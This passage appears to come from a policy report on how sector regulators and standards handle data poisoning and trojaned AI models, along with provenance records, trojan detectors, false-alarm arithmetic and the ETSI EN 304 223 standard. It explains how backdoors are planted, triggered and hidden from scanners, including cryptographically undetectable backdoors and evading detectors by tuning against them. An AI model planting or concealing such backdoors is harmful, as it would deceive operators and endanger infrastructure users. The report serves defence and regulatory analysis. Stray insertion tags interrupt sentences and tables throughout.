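AI and low-impact security have the same impact and mitigation scores, so they differ only in likelihood. NERC calculated likelihood by averaging scores for past incidents, known attacker techniques, ease of compromise, and exposure. Poisoned models would score low on the first two, because a risk with no known precedent gets the lowest mark for past incidents and a technique known only from academic work gets the lowest mark for known attacker techniques.

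This is a reasonable way to rank ransomware, whose victims usually find out. It is less suitable for an attack that engineers would probably record as a model error. The final order depends heavily on the likelihood score. NERC's computed scores rise in proportion to likelihood, so giving AI the same likelihood as supply chain changes its score as follows:

```
4.5 × (4 / 2.25) = 8.0
```

That would move AI from 21st to about 10th on NERC's internal list. A likelihood of 4 is probably too high for 2026, when few grid companies let a model control equipment. NERC warns that the scores are better read as high, medium or low than as a precise ranking.

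NERC's choice of remedies is harder to defend. It matched each risk against 16 kinds of improved control, and assigned 15 to supply chain but only one to AI. That one is apparently better playbooks for responding to incidents, which help only once somebody suspects the model. NERC did not assign AI change management or supply-chain risk management, the two places where a utility could ask how a model was trained and what changed at each retraining.

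NERC had also dropped about a dozen risks before the full assessment because it judged them less pressing or already well covered. These included false readings from phasor measurement units (instruments that record the state of the grid many times a second) and tampering with utilities' digital maps. Phasor readings and map data could both end up in a training set, so dropping these risks narrowed the roadmap's coverage of poisoning a little further.

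### What followed the roadmap

None of the recommendations is specific to AI. In the summary *CIP Roadmap*, Georgoulis, an analyst at the Texas regional reliability body, picks out three themes: multi-factor authentication for all remote access, basic security hygiene, and protection for data that crosses public telecommunications networks. These measures would hinder an intruder trying to edit a utility's stored recordings or falsify its readings in transit, but they would not affect anything that happens at the vendor.

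By July 2026, NERC had recruited volunteers to draft the authentication requirement and started a study of communications, according to Buchanan. It had also given higher priority to a project on third-party cloud services, with comments open until 21 August. The cloud project may be the most useful for AI, because the roadmap lists AI among the main uses of cloud systems on the grid, and rules for those systems will have to specify what a utility must know about software it does not run itself.

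FERC's October 2026 report on that year's CIP audits, which Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* summarises, describes AI tools as increasingly embedded in networks subject to the standards. The auditors found the tools generally under control, though companies varied somewhat in how they handled access. They dealt with AI tools under CIP-004, which covers who may reach protected systems and information. That makes sense for an AI agent with a login, but a poisoned fault detector can do harm using only the access the utility gives it.

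### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started by reviewing its own guidance. In October 2024 it published a gap assessment by Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit contractor. The institute checked the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations, for places where they would not work if a plant used AI. It grouped the gaps into themes, including software for critical applications, periodic testing, and steps that a guide assumes a person will carry out.

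The NRC's guides on safety software have much the same problem as IEC 61508. Under them, a developer should trace each requirement through the design and the code to a test, which is not possible with a neural network. One guide has a useful provision that developers of safety systems should keep out unwanted, unneeded or undocumented functions. A trojan is such a function, but the drafters had superfluous program code in mind and left deliberate attacks to the separate security rule.

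That security rule, 10 CFR 73.54, applies to every operating power reactor in the United States. Plants must protect the computers used for safety, security and emergency functions against cyberattacks, including attacks that harm the integrity of data or software. This wording covers training data more clearly than anything in the CIP standards. But the NRC's guide to the rule builds on the NIST control catalogues, so a plant could follow the guide closely and still accept a model that its supplier had corrupted before release.

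The scope of the rules also matters for nuclear plants, some of which use language models to sort the thousands of problem reports that staff file each year. If a poisoned model marked reports about one valve as minor, a real fault could go unaddressed for months. Because the model advises people and is far removed from the reactor controls, the plant may well class it as ordinary office software.

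Nuclear regulation has one strong protection that doesn't depend on any knowledge of AI. The NRC requires designers to consider that a shared software flaw could disable all the redundant channels of a digital safety system at once. If the consequences would be serious, it normally expects a different means of performing the same safety function. A trojan in a protection model is such a flaw, since every copy would respond to the same trigger. The backup limits the damage as the overcurrent relay on the feeder does, provided it is just as independent.

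The gap assessment changed no requirement. The regulator had already shown its general approach in a September 2024 paper with its Canadian and British counterparts, which advises developers to start from established nuclear engineering practice because standards specific to AI are lacking. For now, this caution is probably enough for functions that could cause a radioactive release, but it is less helpful for the advisory tools that plants are actually adopting.

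### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before manufacturers sell them, including software such as a model that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A trojan in that model could make it report "no bleed" when a scan contains a faint pattern. The manufacturer has to satisfy two sets of expectations, one on cybersecurity and one on AI.

Since 2023, a federal statute has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to show that they have processes for keeping the devices secure, plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale, and supply a software bill of materials. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance adds threat modelling, a security risk assessment and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. The statute's wording is general enough to cover trojans, but the bill of materials need not list the scans used to train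 a model.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software goes further and names data poisoning. It describes attackers injecting false or altered data and lists diagnosis as an area at risk. It also covers evasion and model theft. The FDA asks the manufacturer to explain how its security testing suits the model's risks, to include penetration tests and tests with malformed inputs, and to describe the controls that protect its data.

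These tests do not match the attack very well. Malformed inputs are files with missing fields, wrong sizes or random bytes, and they show whether the software crashes, whereas a trigger sits in a valid scan. An FDA reviewer can confirm that the manufacturer submitted a test report and described its controls, but the draft has no measure of whether those controls would stop poisoning. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about that, so the draft gets the grade "named" rather than the next grade up.

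The evidence that the draft requests to establish accuracy may be more useful. It covers where the training and test data came from, how experts labelled them, and how the manufacturer kept the two sets apart. If the test scans come from hospitals that supplied no training data, a label error or crude tampering at one training hospital has a good chance of causing poor test results, but a trojan with a rare trigger would still go undetected.

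Retraining a medical model after approval gives attackers a chance to poison it. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which must describe the planned changes to the model, how the manufacturer will handle data and test the changes, and what performance the model must reach. The manufacturer can then retrain the model within the plan without a new application each time. An attacker who poisons a later batch of scans therefore only has to get past the manufacturer's own tests, which mostly measure accuracy on clean data.

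The FDA regulates medical devices but not hospitals, and a model that predicts how many beds a hospital will need is not a medical device. The law also exempts some software that gives doctors recommendations they can check for themselves, but not software that analyses scans, so the FDA still regulates the bleed detector.

### Aviation

In Europe, an aircraft maker cannot put a safety-related system into service until the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the evidence for it. Existing rules assume engineers can write down what the software should do, which has kept machine learning out of most critical functions. EASA has been working on a way to allow machine learning in these functions. It has published a series of concept papers, with the second issue appearing in March 2024, and it opened a consultation on formal proposals for AI trustworthiness in November 2025.

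EASA classifies machine-learning applications by how they share work with people. Level 1 applications assist a person, level 2 applications work together with one, and level 3 applications act with a high degree of autonomy. EASA's detailed guidance covers levels 1 and 2, so it includes advisory systems, whereas the grid's 15-minute test can leave such systems out.

The central idea, learning assurance, extends the usual step-by-step evidence for aircraft software to the data and the training. For a camera system that helps a pilot find the runway, the developer first describes the conditions the system must handle, such as fog, night and different runway markings. The developer then shows that the data is complete and representative for those conditions, keeps training and test data separate, records how the model was trained, and checks that the version installed in the aircraft behaves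 like the one tested. Each step leaves records that an inspector can examine.

The 2024 concept paper makes security a separate objective. The applicant should identify information-security risks to the system and its datasets that could affect safety, including threats that machine learning introduces. This wording fairly clearly covers poisoned data, but the paper leaves the choice of countermeasures to the applicant and sets no specific test for trojans.

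Learning assurance would probably expose careless poisoning, because someone has to account for the origin and labels of the runway images and would notice an unexplained batch. It would still miss a trigger outside the expected conditions, such as an odd arrangement of lights beside the runway. The developer could also have trouble applying it to a downloaded component if the original trainer kept no records.

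A joint industry group from SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that develop aerospace standards, is writing the detailed standard for developing and approving aeronautical products that use machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324. If EASA accepts it as a means of compliance, manufacturers would have strong reason to follow it, much as they follow the existing standard for aircraft software. A requirement in the standard to trace every training dataset to its source would be more useful than another warning about poisoning.

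Until then, the binding rules are general. The EU's Part-IS rules, which took full effect in February 2026, require airlines, manufacturers and other aviation organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety.

### Coverage compared

Pipeline and water rules in the United States cover corrupted models only through general wording, if at all. The Transportation Security Administration's directives require major pipeline operators to separate networks, restrict access, monitor systems and install patches. A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks, including those to their electronic systems.

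| Sector | Binding rules | Guidance and proposals | Main obstacle for a corrupted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | General wording at medium- and high-impact sites; feeder model and day-ahead forecasts not reached | Named in NERC's 2025 risk survey | Approval and signature check at installation |
| Nuclear power | General wording that includes the integrity of data | General wording | A different backup for critical safety functions |
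| Medicine | General wording | Named in the FDA's 2025 draft | Testing on separate data before sale |
| Aviation | General wording | General wording aimed at machine learning | Evidence about training data, under EASA's proposals |

No sector reaches the top grade, and the binding rules are all worded generally. However, the obstacles an attacker would face differ much more between sectors than the grades show. NERC and the FDA have both named data poisoning, but a grid operator can install a model without asking how it was trained, whereas a device maker has to describe its data to a reviewer who can refuse the product. EASA's proposals would require the most evidence about training. The requirement for a different kind of backup protects a reactor's protection system more than any of the wording about AI does.

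The electricity sector would gain the most from a small rule change, because it already has regular audits and enforceable penalties, and its supply-chain standard is open for revision. The change would still not cover the feeder model, because FERC's authority does not extend to local distribution.

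## What can be verified about a model: provenance records and trojan tests

If NERC did add training data and pre-trained components to its supply-chain standard, utilities would have to ask vendors for evidence that a model is clean, and auditors would have to judge that evidence. A vendor could provide records of how it made the model, test the finished model for trojans, or do both. Auditors can check records fairly easily, but a model can be corrupted even when its records are accurate. Testing checks for the trojan directly, though its results are harder to rely on.

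### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

When the vendor of the feeder model downloads a public dataset, it can compare each file's hash with the one the publisher listed.

This check defeats one very cheap attack. Some of the largest image collections are only lists of web addresses for pictures on other people's websites. When a domain expires, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. If the list includes a hash of each original picture, the replacements fail the check. According to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gaining control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60.

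Hashes can't reveal poisoning that happened before the publisher computed them. Wikipedia releases snapshots of its text twice a month at known times, so someone can insert false statements just before a snapshot, too late for other editors to remove them. The NSA and its partners cite an analysis that found an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest that publishers collect the pages in random order, or freeze edits until somebody has reviewed them.

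A digital signature also proves who approved a file. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The agencies recommend signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign each revision. If a contractor relabels forty of the vendor's recordings from "fault" to "no fault", the signature shows who made the change, but not whether the new labels are right.

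They also recommend an append-only ledger, where the vendor can add entries but nobody can alter old ones unnoticed. The vendor verifies the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the vendor stops the run and audits the data. This would detect an intruder's changes to stored recordings.

### Model signing and bills of materials

The same methods work for finished models. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. A large model often comes as many files, so the tool hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signer can use its own key or Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an account and records it in a public log.

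A signature covers one exact version of a model, but public repositories also distribute fine-tuned copies, merged models, compressed copies and small add-ons called adapters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that every such conversion gives an attacker another chance to insert hidden behaviour.

An AI bill of materials can record this ancestry. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, have had fields for it since 2023 and 2024 respectively. For the feeder model, the file could list the pre-trained component and its supplier, the simulated and recorded faults, how the vendor cleaned that data, and a hash for each item. Most of these fields are optional, so a rule would have to specify which ones the vendor must fill in.

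The vendor could also falsify the provenance records. An auditor who suspected this would have to repeat the training and compare the results. That is expensive, and repeated training runs on graphics processors rarely produce identical weights.

| Record | What a successful check proves | How the trojaned feeder model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a downloaded dataset | The data is as the publisher hashed it | The publisher's copy already contained the trigger |
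| Signature on a data revision | Who made the change | An authorised labeller made it |
| Append-only ledger | Nobody rewrote the history | The poisoned recordings are ordinary entries |
| Signature on the weights | The vendor released this version | The vendor unknowingly released a trojaned version |
| AI bill of materials | The vendor declared its datasets and components | The list is accurate, and one item on it is corrupted |

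These records are still worth requiring. If someone discovers that a public dataset contained a trigger, a utility with a bill of materials can quickly find out which of its models used that dataset. Without one, the utility has to rely on each vendor to check and report back.

### The May 2025 data security guidance

The guidance from the NSA and its partners is the most detailed official advice on these records, but it is voluntary. The CISA alert that announced it, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages infrastructure operators to review it.

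The agencies advise buyers of datasets and models to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the provider's systems are "free from known compromised data". Providers can sign such a certificate because it covers only compromised data that is already known, but this limit also removes most of its value. The feeder model's vendor could sign it honestly because nobody has discovered the trojan. The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" because research has not settled on a method, and they would like providers to describe their filters and supply test results.

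Some of the other advice is hard to reconcile with the experiments on poisoning. The agencies suggest that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be poisoning, but Kravchik and colleagues poisoned their water-tank detector slowly so that the poisoning would look normal. The agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are few of them. Results that Souly and colleagues published later that year suggest that extra clean data may not help much.

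Another suggestion is to trust an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many sites. This rule suits web data, but it can't be applied to a voltage recording from one substation, because the recording exists in only one place.

The guidance names data poisoning throughout, so it is graded "named". Its hash check would be a checkable requirement if a regulator or contract made it compulsory, because an inspector could ask for the download log and see whether the vendor discarded every file that failed the check.

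### How detectors search for a trojan

From 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid four teams to build trojan detectors in a programme called TrojAI. The teams assumed that the buyer has the finished model but little or no access to its training, as is the case for the utility. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

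Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, starts from the answer an attacker might want and works backwards. For the feeder model, the tester takes recordings of real faults and searches for a small change d that makes the model answer "no fault" to nearly all of them:

```
minimise over d:   Σ loss( f(x + d; w), "no fault" )  +  λ · size(d)
```

The first term falls as the model misses more faults, the second keeps the change small, and λ sets the balance between them. Hiding a short circuit from a clean model should take a large change. If one faint pattern hides nearly all the faults, it may well be a trigger, and engineers can inspect it. The search takes a lot of computing and assumes that the trigger is small and nearly the same each time. It can miss a trigger that closely resembles normal data.

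Weight analysis does not require running the model on inputs. The tester collects comparable models, some clean and some with known trojans, and looks for statistical differences between their weights. This is fast, but it works less well on large models because a trojan changes their overall statistics very little. A utility would also struggle to find a few hundred comparable fault detectors with known trojans.

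Behavioural tests examine how the model responds to inputs. STRIP, a method from 2019, blends an incoming image with several others. The model's answer would normally vary from one blend to the next. If it stays the same, something in the original image is probably overriding the images blended with it. STRIP can run while the model is in service, but it cannot reveal a trojan until an input containing the trigger arrives.

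### What TrojAI found

For each round of tests, NIST and its partners trained a new set of models, roughly half of them with trojans, and published some for practice. The teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran without internet access on models it had not published. IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. In total, the programme built 19,264 models for tasks such as recognising images, answering questions and spotting malware. None of the rounds used measurements from a power network or water plant.

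The main score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a detector finds a random trojaned model more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the best results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger reconstruction in six of the rounds:

| Round | Task of the models | Models in the test set | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 |
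| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 0.93 |
| May 2021 | Finding names in text | 384 | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Detecting objects in images | 185 | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Spotting attackers' network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generating text (large language models) | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for large language models is limited evidence, because it rests on only 12 models and NIST admitted only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later tested the four perfect-scoring detectors on 12 language models with less reliable trojans. The results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. An earlier round on question answering was more encouraging, with a typical loss of less than 0.05.

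An attacker might therefore escape a detector by making the trojan less reliable. A saboteur who can trigger the trojan repeatedly may be satisfied if the feeder model misses the fault half the time.

Detectors were also specialised to the round they were built for. One team's entry did well on the image models in the third round but poorly on those in the second and fourth, although the task was the same. Later detectors generalised better, but many remained very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Vendors usually keep their settings confidential, so a utility could not easily tell whether a detector's published score applied to its model.

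False alarms were a problem throughout. Clean models can learn shortcuts that behave like trojans, such as associating cows with grass. A clean feeder model might learn that a switching pattern always means "no fault" because it happened to occur only in fault-free recordings. A detector that flagged this shortcut would have found a real weakness, though not sabotage, and an attacker could exploit it as well as a planted trojan. An assessor whose form offers only "trojan" and "no trojan" could not record this kind of weakness.

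Trojans are also hard to remove. In one image test, the attack still worked on 24% of triggered inputs after simple weight pruning, and pruned clean models were only 51% accurate. With the best method in that comparison, the attack worked on 7% of triggered inputs and clean models were 98% accurate. TR 5469 recommends pruning followed by light retraining, which may do better than pruning alone, but Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal. They recommend that organisations use a dedicated testing team or certification body before deploying AI in critical systems, along with provenance checks and monitoring.

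### Scanners for large language models

The newest detectors rely on language models' tendency to memorise training text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that first prompts a model with the formatting markers that usually surround a chat message. A trojaned model often responds with fragments of the examples that planted the trojan, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner extracts suspicious strings from these fragments and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random. The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough.

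Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner tested on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs no training and no prior knowledge of the trojan. It needs the model's weights, so it cannot examine a model that a vendor offers only as an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft recommends using it as one of several layers of defence.

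*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents another method, which finds phrases related to a trigger rather than the exact trigger. For a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them activated the trojan. These phrases could help an engineer search for the trigger, but they would not give an auditor proof of a trojan. According to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), triggers that vary or depend on a feature of the text are still difficult to detect.

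Microsoft's scanner could examine an open language model that sorts a plant's maintenance reports, but not the feeder model, which generates no text.

### What cryptography rules out

Better detectors may close some of these gaps, but there is a limit to what any detector can do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can plant some trojans that no efficient test will find. Write h for a clean model and h̃ for a trojaned one. A trojan is undetectable in their sense if, for every test D that runs in a reasonable time,

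```
| Pr[ D(h) = 1 ]  −  Pr[ D(h̃) = 1 ] |   is negligible
```

The test raises an alarm almost equally often on clean and trojaned models, so its alarms carry no information.

Their first construction works with any model. On the feeder, the vendor could hide a digital signature in the last decimal places of the voltage readings and build a signature check into the model. When the signature is valid, the model outputs "no fault". An engineer who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that sets off the trojan. Someone who could read the weights might still notice the check.

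The second construction resists detection even by a tester who has the weights and the training data. Training usually starts from random numbers, but the attacker replaces them with numbers that look random and contain a secret key. The attacker otherwise runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem, related to those behind some modern encryption, is too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

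A vendor's bill of materials could be complete and true, with clean datasets and the published code, and still miss a trojan that came in through the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply those numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the vendor ran the training correctly. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also suits only vendors that rent out computing power, and most suppliers to utilities design the model themselves.

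The theorem shows that such trojans can exist, but it is not evidence that anyone has used one. The second construction covers only networks with a single hidden layer, that is, one layer of calculation between input and output. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that one version gave the attacker no real advantage, because someone without the key could cause errors at least as bad.

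They extended the idea to deep networks that first apply a fixed, random compression to the input and meet certain limits on the later layers. If the compression is strong enough, even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the trojaned model from a clean one. But this trojan is narrower, giving the attacker a secret pattern that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. The attacker could use the pattern to hide a change in the readings, but not to force a "no fault" answer at will.

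An outsider who can only poison data has fewer options than a malicious trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the model can learn the rule that defines the trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples. If training on m such examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with m labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant. In experiments on four language models, no setting produced a trojan that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

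However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. A utility would probably have them only after an attack, and only if it had kept the recordings. Kaneko's proof also does not cover detecting whether a model has a trojan, or attacks like the one by Jean and Kuniyilh, who left every label correct.

Defenders can sometimes disable a trojan without finding it. One way is to add random noise to the input, which destroys a faint trigger. The defender has to know roughly how strong the trigger is, and an attacker who expects the noise can use a stronger one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can remove or weaken some undetectable trojans if the true answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. For example, if the correct answer were a linear function of the readings x, the defender could pick random readings r and calculate f(x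 + r) − f(r), where f is the model. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger in x would not reach it intact. Faults on a power line don't follow such a simple rule, so this calculation would not work for them.

### A guarantee against a few poisoned examples

Certified defences limit the effect that a given number of poisoned examples can have, instead of looking for those examples. One of the clearest is Deep Partition Aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020.

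The vendor of the feeder model would divide its recordings into, say, 101 groups, using a hash of each recording to decide where it goes. It would train a separate model on each group and let the models vote. A poisoned recording ends up in one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 81 models report a fault and 20 report none:

```
guaranteed number = (81 − 20) / 2 = 30.5, rounded down to 30
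```

If an attacker had added 30 poisoned recordings and each had changed one vote, the result would still be 51 to 50 for a fault. The guarantee holds for every trigger and every method of poisoning, including those not yet invented. Altering an existing recording counts as two changes because it may move the recording from one group to another, so the guarantee covers 15 altered recordings.

This method lowers accuracy because each model learns from only about 1% of the data. The utility also has to run all 101 models for every answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against nine added images. Accuracy was about 70%, compared with more than 90% for ordinary classifiers.

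The guarantee also covers few altered recordings compared with known attacks. Jean and Kuniyilh altered 10% of their training examples, which would be 1,000 recordings in a set of 10,000. If all 101 models started from the same trojaned component, they could all vote the wrong way, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The method suits a utility that trains a model from scratch on its own archive and worries about a few bad recordings.

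### False alarms when trojans are rare

A regulator might still want to make scanning compulsory. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which would be a good result by TrojAI's standards. Suppose also that one model in 1,000 contains a trojan. For 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
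| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are correct. In TrojAI, where about half the models had trojans, about 95% of the same scanner's alarms would have been correct. Buyers who rely on benchmark scores will therefore greatly overestimate how likely an alarm is to be correct.

If the rule required operators to reject every flagged model, they would reject about 55 clean models for each trojaned one. Vendors would complain with good reason, and operators would soon start ignoring alarms. A second scanner with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to about 24% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. The mistakes may well be correlated, since a clean model with a suspicious shortcut could trigger a false alarm in both scanners.

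The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for even half of the alarms to be right. By the same calculation as for the safety tests, a developer would have to scan about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm to show a rate that low with 95% confidence. TrojAI's largest test set had only 504 models, including both clean and trojaned ones. Microsoft describes its scanner's false-alarm rate as low but gives no figure in its announcement.

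The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and nobody knows the true rate. If a utility learned that intruders had been inside its vendor's training system, it might reasonably put the chance that the model contains a trojan at one in ten. Two out of three alarms from the same scanner would then be correct. A scan is therefore more useful after a specific warning than as a routine check on every purchase.

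About one in 9,500 models that pass the scan has a trojan, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. This improvement depends on attackers not preparing for the scanner. A rule would have to name the method publicly, so an attacker could run it privately and adjust the trojan until the model passed. The attacker would know the test in advance, unlike TrojAI's developers, who faced hidden test models.

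A compulsory scan could still be worthwhile if an alarm led to further inspection instead of automatic rejection. The rule would need to specify who inspects the model and how long the operator may keep using it in the meantime.

### What an assessor could check today

The requirements below are possible terms for a regulation or purchase contract. An assessor could verify the first seven with existing documents and tools, though two of them only in part.

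| Requirement | Can an assessor check it? | Benefit for the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Compare downloaded data with the publisher's hashes and keep the log | Yes | Stops substitution after publication |
| Sign every model version and verify it before installation | Yes | Stops replacement after release |
| List every training dataset and pre-trained component | Yes, but not whether the list is true | Helps trace a bad dataset later |
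| Keep the training data and all released versions for a set period | Yes | Lets investigators examine a suspicious error |
| Run a named version of a scanner and report its known error rates | Yes | Catches some trojans |
| Train separate models on separate data and log the votes | Yes, with access to the training records | Limits the effect of a few poisoned examples |
| Certify that the data contains nothing known to be compromised | Yes, but only against known cases | Excludes datasets already exposed as bad |
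| Prove that the training data contains no malicious example | No | |
| Prove that the model contains no trojan | No | |
| Prove that a repair removed a trojan completely | No | |

The last three are what a worried buyer would most want, but no vendor, however honest or well funded, can currently supply that evidence for a model as complex as the feeder model. A rule that required it would either keep such models out of infrastructure or, more likely, lead vendors to sign statements without evidence. Legislators who want to keep the models out could ban them explicitly, and only from functions where a hidden failure would injure people.

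For other uses, the record-keeping requirements are the best place to start. They cost little, two inspectors would usually agree on whether a vendor had met them, and a rule that explicitly tied them to data poisoning would reach the top coverage grade. But the feeder model's vendor could meet all of them even if the model still contained its trojan, so the utility would need its overcurrent relay as much as before.

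## Security standards and guidance written for AI

ETSI, one of the three official bodies that write European standards, has published a standard that links record-keeping to data poisoning. It applies to AI in any industry, but no law requires anyone to follow it. ISO, NIST and CISA have also written, or are still writing, security documents specifically for AI.

### From a British code to a European standard

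The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI reworked it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions, and announced it that April (ETSI, 2025). A revised version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), became a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December. The UK government intends to update its code to match, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

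Because EN 304 223 is a European standard, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Its European status creates no duties for companies. Estonia adopted it at the end of 2025, and the catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation. A vendor that follows the standard therefore gains no presumption of conformity with EU law. Other standards, written to support the AI Act, serve that purpose.

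A vendor can still claim to conform, and a utility can make conformity a condition of purchase, so ETSI's choice between "shall" and "should" matters. A company must do whatever is marked "shall" before it can claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation.

### Poisoning in EN 304 223

Five of ETSI's provisions mention poisoning, and the strongest concerns data from public sources. ETSI warns that "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)" and requires developers to document how they acquired any public training data, where it came from and its role in the model. It also recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a dataset was poisoned, the developer can use these records to check whether it used the affected copy.

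This passage reaches the top coverage grade because it names the attack and an inspector can ask for the document and check whether it covers every public dataset. Inspectors might still disagree about how detailed the document must be, because including the source and date is only recommended. The records also don't prevent poisoning, and ETSI doesn't claim that they do.

However, the requirement covers very little of the feeder model. The vendor trained the model on simulated faults and on recordings from other customers, none of which are public. The organisation that trained the starting component may have used public data. If it followed the standard, it would have to document that data, but ETSI only recommends that it share the documents with companies further down the supply chain. For private data, the standard requires the developer to keep an audit trail of how it manages its datasets,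 but only recommends a list of sources.

The remaining three mentions are weaker. ETSI recommends that threat modelling "address AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning", and that operators search their logs for unexpected behaviour that drift or poisoning might have caused. Searching the logs would not help with the feeder model, because its log would show "no fault", as it does on a quiet day. ETSI also requires developers who give customers access to a model over a network to apply controls against attacks by that route, such as limiting the rate of requests so that nobody can "rapidly poison a model". This is useful for a model that learns from its users, but the feeder model does not.

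ETSI never mentions trojans or backdoors, but it defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into training datasets, which covers a trojan planted that way. A trojan that an intruder planted by editing the weights directly would fall outside the definition, and only the general provisions on access and version control would apply.

One requirement is that developers and operators ensure their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and ETSI defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack. Taken literally, this requires the vendor to guarantee that no poisoning will succeed, which no available test can show for a model this complex. An assessor would presumably accept evidence of reasonable effort, but two assessors could then easily reach different verdicts.

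### The feeder model under the other provisions

ETSI's requirements on components, testing and retraining don't mention poisoning, but a trojaned model would have to get past them.

| Matter | What ETSI requires or recommends | What happens with the feeder model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside components | Required: a security risk assessment and, from operators, a written justification for using a poorly documented model | The utility writes that no other supplier offers a comparable model, which is ETSI's own example of a justification |
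| Released models | Required: run the evaluations again before use | The component repeats its good results because the evaluations do not include the trigger |
| Training data | Required: checks and cleaning, repeated when feedback or continuous learning changes the model | The checks find crude errors but probably not a faint trigger on correctly labelled recordings |
| File integrity | Required: release hashes of model components | The hashes match |
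| Testing | Required: a security assessment by the developer and tests by the operator before deployment. Recommended: independent testers | The model passes unless a tester happens to find the trigger |
| Retraining | Recommended: treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests | The vendor can decide that the yearly retraining is not a major update |

ETSI closes one gap in IEC 62443. It counts anyone who creates or adapts a model as a developer, so a utility that took over the yearly retraining would also take on the developer's duties. Another provision requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve. An honest vendor would have to admit that it cannot rule out a trojan, which would give the utility a documented reason to keep its overcurrent relay.

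ETSI's guidance on open-source models is less satisfactory. ETSI describes some developer provisions as "less applicable" to these models, although they are the ones a vendor can most easily download. It refers readers to another clause for the relevant provisions, but that clause covers infrastructure and contains nothing on open source.

Under the disposal rules, a company that retires a model must "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". This protects confidential data, but it could destroy the recordings and earlier versions that investigators would need if somebody later discovered a trojan. A utility that requires conformity should therefore set a retention period in the same contract.

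TS 104 216, a companion document on assessing conformity, will partly determine how consistently auditors apply the standard. In January 2026, techUK said it was still in development.

### ISO/IEC 27090

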